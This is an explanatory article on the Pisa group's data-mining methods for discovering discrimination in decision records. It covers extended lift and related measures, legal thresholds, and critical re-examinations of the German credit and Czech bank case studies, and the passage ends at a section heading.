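# Discrimination discovery by Salvatore Ruggieri and colleagues: rules, legal reasoning and the DCUBE tool

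## How records of past decisions can show discrimination

In civil rights law, discrimination means treating people worse because they belong to a group, without regard to their individual merit. Laws in the United States, the European Union and many other places forbid it on grounds such as race, sex and age in decisions about loans, jobs and tenancies. These decisions leave records of who applied, in what circumstances and with what result. Discrimination discovery searches these records for groups that fared worse than others, and for the situations in which they did. Salvatore Ruggieri, Dino Pedreschi and Franco Turini, computer scientists at the University of Pisa, were by their own account the first to do this with data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large datasets.

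### The task

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini define the task in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (2010). The analyst supplies a dataset of past decisions, a list of groups that may have suffered discrimination, and a criterion for when unequal treatment counts as unlawful. The procedure must find every pair of a group and a context that meets the criterion. A context is a subset of the records, such as all applicants for a used-car loan.

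Finding every context in which discrimination occurs is hard because there are so many to check. A bank may refuse men and women equally often overall, while older women hardly ever get a car loan. A statistician who already suspects this can check it with standard methods, but perhaps nobody suspects it. If records have twenty attributes with four possible values each, and a context either fixes an attribute at one value or leaves it open, there are 5²⁰ possible contexts, about 95 trillion. Most of them match no record, but no analyst could list the rest by hand.

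The records also often lack the attribute needed to show discrimination. Many lenders do not record race, and in many countries they are not allowed to. A bank that refuses applicants from one neighbourhood may still, in effect, be refusing one ethnic group, a practice known as redlining, and the analyst needs outside information such as a census to detect it.

*Discrimination aware data mining* by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), a paper for the data-mining conference KDD, introduced the idea of a discriminatory rule and showed that deleting the sensitive attributes from a dataset does not guarantee fairness. In 2009 the same Pisa group presented work on statistical significance at the SIAM data-mining conference (SDM) and on legal argument at ICAIL, a conference on artificial intelligence and law. In 2010 the group published a longer version of the legal work in the journal *Artificial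 Intelligence and Law* and a full account of the method in the journal *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data* (TKDD). It also presented DCUBE, a database tool, at the SIGMOD conference that year. A book chapter, *The Discovery of Discrimination* by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), combines this work in one framework.

### Direct and indirect, discovery and prevention

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A bank that turns women away because they are pregnant discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral requirement puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

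The Pisa papers keep the legal terms "direct" and "indirect" but use them differently. Their "direct" analysis is for records that contain the protected attribute, and their "indirect" analysis is for records that do not. Suppose a bank lends only to people in full-time work and so refuses more women than men. In law, this could count as indirect discrimination, but if the bank's records include sex, the gap will appear in the direct analysis. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the direct technique picks up the effects of both kinds of discrimination. Its results therefore show that outcomes differed between recorded groups, but not whether anyone used group membership to decide.

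Discovery also differs from prevention. Banks and employers increasingly use classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones. If employers used to turn pregnant women away from certain jobs, a classifier trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same as a general rule. Prevention means building a classifier that does not discriminate even though it was trained on discriminatory decisions. Ruggieri and colleagues see three ways to attempt this: alter the training data, alter the learning algorithm, or correct the finished model. Discovery examines decisions already made by people or machines, without changing the decision process, so an analyst can also use it to check whether prevention worked.

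### Rules, groups and contexts

The method runs on classification rules, statements of the form "if these attribute values, then this decision", written X → C. The part before the arrow is the premise and the part after it the conclusion. A computer finds such rules by counting. Imagine a bank with 1,000 records, 400 of them applications for used-car loans. Of those 400 applicants, 100 belong to a protected group, and the bank refused 40 of the 100. The rule "protected group, used car → refused" then has two numbers attached to it:

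- Its support is 4%, because 40 of the 1,000 records satisfy both premise and conclusion.
- Its confidence is 40%, because 40 of the 100 records that satisfy the premise also satisfy the conclusion.

The confidence of a rule X → C is conf(X → C) = supp(X,C) / supp(X), where supp(X) is the share of all records that contain X. Here, confidence is the observed refusal rate among the people whom the premise describes, not a degree of certainty. Established algorithms can list every rule whose support is above a minimum that the analyst sets. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that this minimum also has a legal meaning, because it determines the smallest number of possible victims that the analyst will consider.

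To reason about discrimination, the analyst splits a rule's premise into the part that names a protected group, A, and the part that gives the context, B, so the rule reads A,B → C. The analyst lists the potentially discriminatory (PD) itemsets, which are combinations of attribute values, such as "female and older", or single values, such as "female". Ruggieri and colleagues consider single values alone too narrow, because people can suffer for a combination of traits that would not harm them separately. They illustrate this with the superstition about a black cat crossing your path, which depends on all three details together. A similar pattern appears in American courts in "gender-plus" claims, where the complaint concerns sex together with another characteristic.

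If two itemsets are on the list, their combination must be on it too. For example, a list that contains "female" and "older" must also contain "female and older". This fits the intuition that people in the overlap of two disadvantaged groups may be worse off still. The condition also ensures that every premise splits into A and B in exactly one way, where A is the largest PD part of the premise. If there were two different largest parts, their combination would also be PD and would be larger than either, which is a contradiction. Without a unique split, one rule could have two contexts and so two different scores.

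A rule with a PD itemset in its premise is a PD rule, and a rule without one is potentially non-discriminatory (PND). The analyst's list of PD itemsets determines these labels before any discrimination is measured, so a PD rule may reflect no unfairness. A PND rule about a neighbourhood may also conceal a good deal of unfairness.

### Extended lift

What remains is to measure how much worse the group did. Ruggieri and colleagues use an invented example from New York. Among all people in the city's records, 25% receive the bad credit class. Among Black people in the same records, 75% do. The extended lift of the second rule is the ratio of the two confidences:

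extended lift = conf(A,B → C) / conf(B → C) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Adding "Black" to the premise triples the rate of bad credit. The analyst chooses a threshold, α, and calls a PD rule α-discriminatory if its extended lift is at least α, and α-protective if it is lower. With α = 3, the New York rule just meets the threshold and is α-discriminatory. With α = 3.5, it is α-protective. The threshold is meant to mark the border between acceptable and unacceptable inequality, so it has to come from law or the analyst's judgement rather than from the mathematics.

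The used-car example shows another way to read the measure. Suppose the bank also refused 60 of the 300 applicants outside the protected group:

| Used-car applicants | Refused | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Others | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The protected group's refusal rate is 40% and the overall rate is 25%, so the extended lift is 40 / 25, or 1.6. Dividing the group's share of refusals (40%) by its share of applicants (25%) also gives 1.6. The two calculations always agree, and the second connects the measure to an idea common in discrimination law, that a group's over-representation among those denied a benefit is a sign of less favourable treatment.

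Extended lift can understate discrimination against a large protected group, because the comparison rate includes the group itself. If the group makes up a share s of the context, its extended lift can never exceed 1/s. Suppose women are half of the applicants and a bank refuses all of them and none of the men. The overall refusal rate is 50%, so the extended lift is only 2. An analyst using a threshold of α = 3 would miss this discrimination, even though it is as extreme as possible.

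### Other measures, and where they disagree

Comparing the protected group with everyone else avoids that problem. Write p₁ for the refusal rate in the protected group (0.40 in the table), p₂ for the rate among the others (0.20) and p for the overall rate (0.25). Pedreschi and colleagues set out a family of measures, of which these are the main ones:

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Group fares worse if |
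|---|---|---|---|
| Extended lift | p₁ / p | 1.6 | above 1 |
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 0.20 | above 0 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 2 | above 1 |
| Selection ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | 0.75 | below 1 |
| Odds ratio | p₁(1 − p₂) / p₂(1 − p₁) | 2.67 | above 1 |

The risk ratio compares refusal rates, and members of the protected group were refused twice as often as the others. The selection ratio, called "relative chance" in the chapter, compares acceptance rates, and members of the protected group got the loan three-quarters as often. The odds ratio compares refusals per acceptance, which were 40 to 60 in the protected group and 60 to 240 among the others. It equals the risk ratio divided by the selection ratio.

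No measure has general legal authority. According to the chapter, UK law mentions the risk difference (it cites the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975), the EU Court of Justice has emphasized the risk ratio more, and American laws and courts mainly use the selection ratio. The chapter is less reliable on the sources of particular legal wording. It attributes one test, whether "a higher proportion of people without the attribute comply", to EU directives in one place and to Australian legislation in another.

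It also attributes the best-known American threshold, the four-fifths rule, to the Equal Pay Act of 1963. The rule comes from section 4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so a ratio of 0.75 falls below the threshold. But the Guidelines cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, not loans, and they do not apply to age discrimination. An analyst who uses 0.8 as a cut-off for older applicants in credit data is therefore applying an employment standard without a legal basis.

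Even in employment, the rule's future is uncertain. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department advised the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. Under the opinion, statistics can still be one kind of evidence from which a court infers intent. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends the statute nor ends private and state-law claims. The EEOC has also planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027.

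The choice between measures can reverse a finding. Suppose a lender refuses 4% of a protected group and 1% of everyone else. The risk ratio, which compares refusal rates, is 4. The selection ratio, which compares acceptance rates, is 0.96 / 0.99, or 0.97, which passes the four-fifths test. Now suppose an employer with very few places rejects 98% of the protected group and 96% of the others. The risk ratio is 1.02, which is close to equal, but the selection ratio is 0.02 / 0.04, or 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold. Each ratio magnifies the gap when the outcome it counts is rare. Pedreschi and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure brings in a moral criterion for how bad a given inequality is. That seems right, and it means that a ranking of the "most discriminatory" contexts depends partly on the judgment of whoever chose the measure.

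None of these ratios accounts for chance. An employer who hires three of five women and four of five men has a selection ratio of 0.75, the same as the bank with 400 applicants, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. Under the EEOC Guidelines, a difference beyond the four-fifths line may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The Pisa group added confidence intervals and significance tests in its 2009 SDM paper. These tests cannot replace the measures, because they rank rules by how unlikely the result would be under equal treatment. A mild disadvantage across a large population can therefore rank above a severe one in a small community, the kind of hidden niche the search is meant to find.

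## Direct discrimination: the search through the German credit data

If the records show who belongs to a protected group, an analyst can compute the extended lift of every PD rule and keep those that reach the threshold α. Ruggieri and colleagues did this with the German credit dataset, a public file on 1,000 customers of a German bank, each labeled "good" or "bad". The labels record how loans turned out, but the researchers treated them as the bank's credit decisions. The file's documentation also had serious errors, which the statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected in a 2019 report.

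### Why one lift is not enough

Let γ be the confidence of a PD rule A,B → C, and δ the confidence of its base rule B → C, which keeps the context and drops the group. The test for α-protection, whether γ/δ is below α, covers one outcome at a time, so where there are only two outcomes, the result can depend on which one the analyst picks. Ruggieri and colleagues give an example from the German data, about people who had no checking account and wanted credit for a used car:

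| Outcome | Non-single women | Everyone in the context | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 84.6% | 96.3% | 0.88 |
| Bad credit | 15.4% | 3.7% | 4.15 |

Both rows describe the same people. The women's rate of good credit is 12% below the average, which looks mild, but their rate of bad credit is more than four times the average.

The analyst does not need to extract the second rule to find this out. With two outcomes, the confidence of the opposite rule is 1 − γ and that of its base rule is 1 − δ, so the opposite lift is (1 − γ)/(1 − δ). A PD rule is strongly α-protective if both lifts are below α, and strongly α-discriminatory if either reaches it. The procedure therefore uses the larger of the two:

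glift(γ, δ) = γ/δ if γ ≥ δ, and (1 − γ)/(1 − δ) otherwise

This number is never below 1, because a group that gets one outcome less often than average must get the other more often. A group with unusually many good outcomes can score as high as one with unusually many bad ones, so the analyst has to check whether a high-scoring group was favored or disfavored.

A less obvious drawback of strong α-protection is that it can let in a rule with fewer possible victims than the minimum support. The good-credit rule above is based on 11 women, which meets the minimum of 1%, or ten records, but the bad-credit rule is based on only two.

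### The search procedure

The search has four steps:

1. An existing program finds all frequent itemsets, meaning combinations of attribute values that occur in at least a minimum share of the records.
2. The procedure takes each itemset that includes an outcome and removes the outcome. The remainder is the premise of a rule, and the supports of the two itemsets give the rule's confidence.
3. It splits the premise into the group A and the context B. Rules without a PD part go into a PND list and the others into a PD list, both sorted by the size of B.
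4. For each PD rule, it looks up the base rule B → C in the PND list, computes the lift, and outputs the rule if the lift is at least α.

The lookup in step 4 always succeeds because everyone who satisfies A, B and C also satisfies B and C, so if the longer combination is frequent, the shorter one is too. The program doesn't need to read the records again after step 1, and it misses nothing that meets the chosen minimum support.

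### What the search found

Ruggieri and colleagues marked four items as potentially discriminatory: "female div/sep/mar", which they took to mean women who are not single; an age above 52.6; "unemp/unskilled non res", for unemployed people or unskilled non-residents; and "foreign worker". Any combination of these also counted. They ran the search at three levels of minimum support on an ordinary PC:

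| Minimum support | Frequent itemsets | PD rules | PND rules | Extracting rules | Checking against α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 records) | 6.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.27 million | 38 s | 13.5 s |
| 0.5% (5 records) | 26.8 million | 6.4 million | 5.3 million | 163 s | 55 s |
| 0.3% (3 records) | 79.0 million | 20.0 million | 15.9 million | 519 s | 165 s |

A thousand records can yield 20 million PD rules because the contexts overlap. One person with twenty recorded attributes satisfies 2²⁰ (over a million) combinations of those attributes. The method works as a way of searching, since even the largest run took under twelve minutes once the itemsets were available.

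These are the individual rules the paper presents, apart from the used-car pair above. "Records" means the number of people who satisfy both the premise and the outcome.

| Group | Context | Outcome | Records | Confidence | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-single women | No known savings | Bad | 13 | 27% | 17.8% | 1.52 |
| Non-single women | Skilled job held 1–4 years, real estate | Bad | 11 | 48% | 20% | 2.39 |
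| Over 52.6 | Job held 1–4 years, two existing credits | Bad | 5 | 100% | 28% | 3.60 |
| Non-single women over 52.6 | Used car | Bad | 3 | 100% | 16.5% | 6.06 |
| Over 52.6 | Job held 1–4 years, savings of at least 1,000 | Bad | 2 | 100% | 11% | 9 |
| Non-single women | Job held under a year, no known property, no supporting party | Good | 5 | 100% | 47% | 2.14 |

With α = 3, the rule about women without known savings is α-protective, and the one about older women who wanted a used car is α-discriminatory. The last rule favors a protected group, and Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that it might reflect affirmative action.

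They also report that the highest lifts came mostly from rules ending in bad credit, and take this to confirm that the four items mark disadvantaged groups. This is weak evidence on its own, because only 30% of the customers have the bad label. Across the whole file, a rule ending in "bad" can therefore reach a lift of 3.3 and a rule ending in "good" only 1.43, whichever group it names. Their comparison with "male single" and people aged about 41 to 52 as the listed groups is a better check. Rules ending in bad credit were then much rarer and had lower lifts.

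### How much of this is chance

Among the five bad-credit rules in the table, the lift rises as the number of people falls. The rule with a lift of 9 concerns 18 people with substantial savings who had held their jobs for one to four years. Only two of the 18 were older than 52.6, and they were also the only two with bad credit. If age had nothing to do with credit, the chance of this would be 1 in 153, because 18 people form 153 possible pairs.

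That would be reasonably strong evidence if someone had suspected this group beforehand, but the search went through millions of rules. In a thousand independent contexts like this one, chance alone would produce six or seven such results. The rule's support, 0.2%, is below the lowest minimum support in the table of running times, so finding it took a wider search than any listed there.

The other striking rules are not much better supported. With a bad-credit rate of 16.5%, three randomly chosen used-car applicants would all have bad credit about once in 220 tries. For the rule that favors women, if five people each had a 47% chance of good credit, all five would have it about once in 45 tries.

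Extended lift makes this worse, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the base rate. A lift of 9 requires a context where bad credit is rare and a group where nearly everyone has it, and a group of two or three is far more likely to meet the second condition by luck than a group of thirty. Sorting rules by lift therefore tends to put the least reliable ones at the top. The high lifts depend heavily on tiny groups. When Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini of the Pisa group later searched the same data with a minimum support of 2%, or 20 records, the highest extended lift was 1.81 (*A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, 2012).

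The group had addressed statistical significance earlier, in its SDM paper *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009). There they compute their measures from a two-by-two table for each rule (protected or not, refused or granted) and apply standard statistical methods for comparing proportions. In the invented used-car table earlier, the two refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 9 to 31 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the interval runs from about −14 to 54 points, and the data are compatible with no disadvantage.

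Tests of this kind treat each rule as if it were the only one examined, and the paper's abstract mentions no correction for the number of rules searched. The two-person rule would occur by chance with probability 1/153, or 0.0065, so it passes an exact test at both the usual 5% level and the 1% level. Even if no group differed from any other in any context, a 5% test could flag up to 72,500 of the 1.45 million PD rules, and up to a million of the 20 million.

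The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 million rules, the level becomes 2.5 in a billion. In the used-car context, a group of about 11 people would meet it only if all of them had bad credit, and none of the rules with a lift above 3 comes close. Bonferroni's correction is probably too strict for this search, since the same few people appear in thousands of overlapping rules. A fairer check would repeatedly shuffle the good and bad labels at random, rerun the whole search, and record the highest lift. At 1% minimum support, extracting and checking the rules took under a minute, so hundreds of repetitions would have been practical on the hardware of the time.

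One defence of the search is that it is only meant to produce leads. In their 2012 study, Pedreschi and colleagues describe the top rules as prima facie evidence for an analyst to screen by hand. That is a sensible use, but an analyst has time for perhaps a few hundred rules, and the ranking also depends on the measure. Pedreschi and colleagues compared the top 1,000 rules under different measures and found the least overlap between the risk ratio, favored in EU law, and the selection ratio, favored in US law. One rule with a risk ratio of 7.8 was not among the top 1,000 by selection ratio.

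### What the German records actually record

The labels in the German credit data record whether borrowers repaid, not whether the bank granted credit, so more careful statistics would not fix the case study. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the page for the corrected release, defines the class as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, draw on Grömping's report and add that everyone in the file had received a loan, between 1973 and 1975. Ruggieri and colleagues, however, describe the file as past decisions to grant or deny credit. They contrast it with a Czech bank's file, which they say holds "behaviours, not decisions" because it shows whether borrowers repaid.

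Nobody in the file was refused credit, so none of the rules can show that the bank turned anyone away. The lift of 6.06 comes from three borrowers who broke their contracts. The misreading also appears in MPI-SWS's lecture slides, *Discrimination Discovery*, which restate this rule with the outcome "credit = deny".

Repayment records can even make discrimination look like favourable treatment. A bank that holds one group to a higher standard lends only to the safest members of that group, who will then have fewer bad loans than other borrowers. The rule with a lift of 2.14, which looked like possible affirmative action, describes five people who honoured their loan contracts. Their repayment record is equally consistent with a bank that was unusually strict with people like them.

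The sample also heavily over-represents bad credits, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, so 30% is not the bank's real rate of bad loans. The over-representation pulls extended lifts for bad credit towards 1, so they would probably have been larger in the bank's full records, but the odds ratio would not change.

#### Sex

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the original data used a single code for non-single women and single men, so no one can tell a borrower's sex from the item "female div/sep/mar". All the rules above about "non-single women", including the used-car pair that motivated strong α-protection, therefore describe a mixed group of unknown composition. The arithmetic still illustrates the definition, but the three "older women" behind the lift of 6.06 may include older single men. The comparison group, "male single", must also be mislabelled, because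 single men share a code with non-single women.

#### Foreign workers

The old documentation also reversed the coding of "foreign worker". Fabris and colleagues note that, read literally, it implies that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German codebook for the data, lists foreign workers as 1.33% of one credit class and 4.71% of the other. With 300 bad and 700 good credits, only 4 and 33 people fit those percentages. That makes 37 foreign workers, so the case study's item "foreign worker = yes" marked the other 963 borrowers.

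Fabris and colleagues note that the reversal leaves numerical results unchanged and matters mainly for interpretation and exploratory analysis. Discrimination discovery is exploratory analysis that produces a list of rules for people to read, so the error matters here. It also affects the rule counts. If an item that 96% of people satisfy is added to a PND rule, the rule's support usually stays almost the same, and the result counts as a PD rule. A large share of the 1.45 million PD rules are probably ordinary rules with this item added.

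Of the actual foreign workers, 4 in 37 (11%) had bad credit, against 296 in 963 (31%) of the others. They may have been better payers, or the bank may have accepted only the safest of them; the data don't show which. With only four bad cases, no rule linking them to bad credit could reach a support of 0.5%, let alone 1%. The codebook's percentages for jobs imply a similar limit for the "unemp/unskilled non res" group, which has 22 members and seven bad cases. The search can therefore reveal little about small minorities unless the analyst sets the minimum support so low that chance dominates the results.

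#### Age

Age is the only protected attribute in the case study that keeps its meaning. But its boundaries (30.2, 41.4 and 52.6) are exactly 11.2 years apart, which suggests that software divided the age range into equal intervals. Moving a boundary by a few years could add people to the two-person group and change its lift considerably.

### The dataset in recent research

The Pisa group could not have known of corrections that appeared nearly a decade later, but later researchers could. Fabris and colleagues found 35 uses of the German data in 558 articles on fair algorithms from 2014 to mid-2021. They think that early works, including the Pisa group's 2008 paper, helped to make this dataset and two others standard benchmarks. They consider any experiment that extracts sex from the German data "noisy at best".

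The warning has had limited effect. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 37 studies that use the dataset, more than use any other except Adult, which contains US census records. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) calls it a reliable benchmark and lists gender among its attributes. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses sex, foreign-worker status and age as protected variables. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still derives gender from the personal-status field and counts "male single" as male.

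*Representation Fidelity* (2026) chooses the dataset more deliberately, to study whether the data behind a decision match people's descriptions of themselves. It argues that the dataset's age and excess of bad credits matter less for that purpose than for credit scoring. That argument is reasonable, and a similar one justifies using the dataset to test an algorithm's speed, since the meaning of the labels is irrelevant there. Neither argument justifies using it to draw conclusions about how a bank treated women. The corrected release at least labels foreign workers correctly, but it contains only 37 of them.

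## Indirect discrimination: what can be inferred when race or sex is not recorded

When no column shows who belongs to the protected group, every rule extracted from the data is a PND rule, and the direct search finds nothing. The analyst then has to combine these rules with background rules, drawn from sources such as census figures, that link a neutral attribute to a protected group. The standard example is redlining, where the neutral attribute is the neighborhood.

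### Redlining, by counting people

Ruggieri and colleagues extend their invented New York example with a rule about one neighborhood, 10451, where 95% of people are in the bad credit class, compared with 25% in the whole city. The credit file does not record race, but according to census data, 80% of the neighborhood's residents are Black.

Of 1,000 residents, 950 have bad credit, 50 have good credit, and 800 are Black. The race of the 50 with good credit is unknown, so the analyst assumes the case most favorable to the lender, that all 50 are Black. Even then, 750 of the 800 Black residents have bad credit. That is 93.75%, or 3.75 times the city average, so an analyst with a threshold of α = 3 can call the lending discriminatory without knowing any individual's race.

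The analysis compares Black residents of one neighborhood with the whole city. It doesn't show that they fared worse than their neighbors, and in the case just described they fared slightly better, because all 200 of the other residents had bad credit. The citywide comparison suits redlining, which harms everyone in the area. To use it in this method, the analyst lists "Black and living in 10451" as the PD itemset, without listing the neighborhood alone, and treats the city as the context.

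The argument works here because the rate of bad credit is so high. Suppose that only 40% of the 1,000 residents had bad credit, compared with 25% in the city. Those 400 people could include all 200 residents who aren't Black, which would leave 200 of the 800 Black residents, or 25%. This method therefore couldn't show that the neighborhood's Black residents had a higher rate of bad credit than the city.

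### The general bound

In most cases the protected group A does not sit entirely inside the neutral category D. Some women are young and some are not, for example, and some young people are men. Theorem 6.2 of the 2010 paper covers this situation with four quantities, all measured within a context B:

- γ = conf(D,B → C), the rate of outcome C among people with the neutral attribute D.
- δ = conf(B → C), the rate among everyone in the context.
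- β₁, a lower bound on conf(A,B → D), the share of the protected group that has D.
- β₂, a lower bound on conf(D,B → A), the share of people with D who belong to the protected group.

The first two come from the bank's file and the other two from background rules. The theorem states that

conf(A,B → C) ≥ (β₁/β₂)(β₂ + γ − 1)

The proof needs only counting. Suppose for the moment that β₁ and β₂ are the exact shares.

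1. Among people with D, a share β₂ belongs to A and a share γ has outcome C. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, they must overlap, so at least β₂ + γ − 1 of the people with D are in both.
2. This is a share of D, but the analyst wants a share of A. The people in both A and D make up β₁ of A and β₂ of D, so D is β₁/β₂ times as large as A.
3. Multiplying the two results gives the share of A that certainly has outcome C.
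4. The formula can also be written β₁(1 − (1 − γ)/β₂). As long as it is positive, it rises with both β₁ and β₂, so an analyst who knows only lower bounds gets a weaker result that is still true.

Dividing the lower bound on conf(A,B → C) by δ gives a lower bound on the extended lift. The same argument applied to the opposite outcome gives an upper bound on conf(A,B → C), which the analyst needs in order to check strong α-protection, the test that looks at both outcomes.

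Neither background figure is enough alone. Suppose nearly all the young people in a context are women, so β₂ is high, but 99% of the women are older. Then the treatment of young people affects only 1% of the women. Now suppose all the women are young, so β₁ is 1, but most of the young people are men. Then the young people with bad credit could all be men. In the redlining example, β₁ is 1 by definition, since every Black resident of 10451 lives in 10451.

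Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the German credit dataset, from which they pretend to have removed the protected attributes. The context is people with a critical credit history, little in savings, no checking account and at least 2.8 years at their current residence. Only 2.7% of them have bad credit, but among those aged up to 30.2 the rate is 16.7%. Suppose an analyst also knows that at least 95% of these young people are non-single women, and that at least 70% of the non-single women in the context are young. The theorem then gives

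(0.7/0.95)(0.95 + 0.167 − 1) = 0.086

At least 8.6% of the women have bad credit, which is 3.19 times the rate for the context. The researchers could check this against the full file, where the true figure is 3.37. (The item for "non-single women" also covers single men.)

The bound is close to the truth here, but it depends heavily on β₂:

| β₁ | β₂ | Lower bound on the lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.19 |
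| 0.665 | 0.95 | 3.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.93 |

Lowering β₁ by 5% lowers the bound by 5%, but lowering β₂ by about as much lowers it by 40%, because the guaranteed overlap β₂ + γ − 1 falls from 11.7% of the young people to 6.7%. At a β₂ of about 0.87, the bound falls to 1 and shows no disadvantage. When an outcome is rare even among people with D, the neutral attribute has to identify the protected group almost perfectly for the bound to show a disadvantage.

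### Inferring from the other group

The theorem cannot handle the most obvious case, where a rule concerns men and the protected group is women. No one in D then belongs to A, so β₂ is zero. But if men did better than average, women must have done worse, and a second theorem provides a way to calculate this.

Let γ now be the rate of outcome C among people outside the protected group, and β the protected group's share of the context. The overall rate δ is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so the protected group's rate has to be

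conf(A,B → C) = γ + (δ − γ)/β

The context in the paper's example is single men in the German file who had held their jobs for one to four years, rented their homes and wanted credit for a new car. Of these men, 90% had good credit, including all the national workers. If foreign workers are exactly half of the context, 20% of them had bad credit. That is twice the overall rate of 10%, so the lift is 2.0, the true value in the file.

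Ruggieri and colleagues then suppose that the analyst knows only that the share of foreign workers is between 49.5% and 50.5%. Their formula gives a lower bound of 1.62, a large drop for such a small uncertainty. The drop is avoidable, because the share appears twice in their version of the formula and they insert 49.5% in one place and 50.5% in the other, although it can't be both. With 50.5% in both places, the foreign workers' rate of bad credit is at least 19.8% and the lower bound is 1.98.

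A worse problem with the example is that the file's coding of foreign workers is reversed, so the foreign workers were the ones with the perfect record and the others did worse. The foreign-worker item is also the only listed item in the file to which the second theorem applies, so all of the paper's German results for this theorem name the wrong group.

### How much an analyst can infer in practice

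To test the first theorem, Ruggieri and colleagues needed many background rules. They extracted them from the German file itself, taking every sufficiently frequent rule that links neutral attributes to a protected group. The background figures were therefore exact. At a minimum support of 1%, the procedure had 2.1 million background rules, far more than the thousands the researchers expect real sources to supply.

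The program combines each PND rule with the background rules that share its premise, and tries every way of splitting that premise into a neutral attribute D and a context B. It can skip many combinations early. For example, if β₂ is no greater than 1 − γ, the bound for that outcome is zero in every context. Such checks reduced the running time from 434 to 136 seconds at α = 2.

With all background rules available and a minimum support of 0.3%, or three records, the program inferred 390 PD rules that were strongly discriminatory at α = 4. When the researchers allowed only background rules with at most three items in the premise, the strongest result was two rules at 2.45. The 390 rules thus depend on knowing, for example, what share of the young people with a certain credit history, savings level, job and type of housing are women, which no census reports. Even background rules with three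 items may be unavailable if one of the items is a credit history.

A census also counts residents, while the theorem requires shares among the people in the bank's file. Black residents of a neighborhood may apply for loans less often than others, or may go to a different bank. This matters little in the redlining example, where the bound would still be 3.67 times the city average if 60% of the people in the file were Black instead of 80%. In the German example, an error of five percentage points in the same figure removed much of the result. Indirect discovery is most dependable for blatant cases, where nearly everyone in an area gets the bad outcome.

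### Repayment at a Czech bank

Ruggieri and colleagues also applied the method to loan data from a Czech bank, which the organizers of the PKDD data-mining conference released for a 1999 competition. Their version has 827 cases and 15 attributes, including the client's sex and age, the loan's size and duration, and statistics on crime, wages and unemployment in the client's district. The outcome is whether the client repaid without problems. The researchers chose women and people over 56.5 years old as the groups to check for discrimination.

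Since the data contain no refusals, the study looks for patterns that could lead to discrimination rather than for past discrimination. Economists distinguish two reasons for treating a group worse. Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analyzed in 1957, comes from dislike of the group, and Becker argued that it costs an employer money in a competitive market. Statistical discrimination means judging individuals by their group's average record. It can be profitable, which makes it more tempting, but it is still illegal. A bank that searches its repayment records for risky clients may find patterns that amount to statistical discrimination once it turns them into lending rules.

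The search found, for example, that older people had repayment problems 6.17 times as often as average among clients without a credit card who lived in high-crime districts and had loans of 30 to 42 months. The older clients' rate was 50%, which, given the rule's support of 0.3%, is probably three people out of six. A rule about older women, with a rate of 43% and a lift of 3.47, is probably based on three people out of seven. Groups this small would be a poor basis for a bank's policy, even if the law allowed it.

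The main example is of indirect discrimination. Its context is clients with loans of the same length in districts with the highest crime and unemployment. Of these clients, 6% had repayment problems, but the rate was 25% among those whose district had at most two cities. The bank might therefore want to refuse future applicants from such districts, a policy that doesn't mention age. But all the clients in the context from such districts were over 56.5 years old (β₂ = 1), and they made up 80% of the older clients in the context (β₁ = 0.8).

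Ruggieri and colleagues conclude that the inferred rule about older people is strongly discriminatory, with a lift of 4.2, but their own theorem gives a lower figure. Of every 100 older clients in the context, 80 lived in districts with at most two cities, and 20 of those 80 had trouble repaying. The other 20 clients may all have repaid without trouble, so the guaranteed minimum rate of trouble is 20%. Dividing that by 6% gives a lift of about 3.3. The published 4.2 is 25% divided by 6%, which is the lift for the districts, not for older people. Rounding in the published percentages cannot explain the difference.

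The percentages would also fit a context of only 16 people, one of whom had a problem loan. The researchers' plot of inferred rules suggests that small numbers are a general problem. At a minimum support of 1%, about nine cases, the indirect method found no rule with a lift of even 1.05. The study is right that an innocent-looking lending rule can burden older people, but it offers very little evidence of such a pattern in this bank's data.

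### Bounds from privacy attacks

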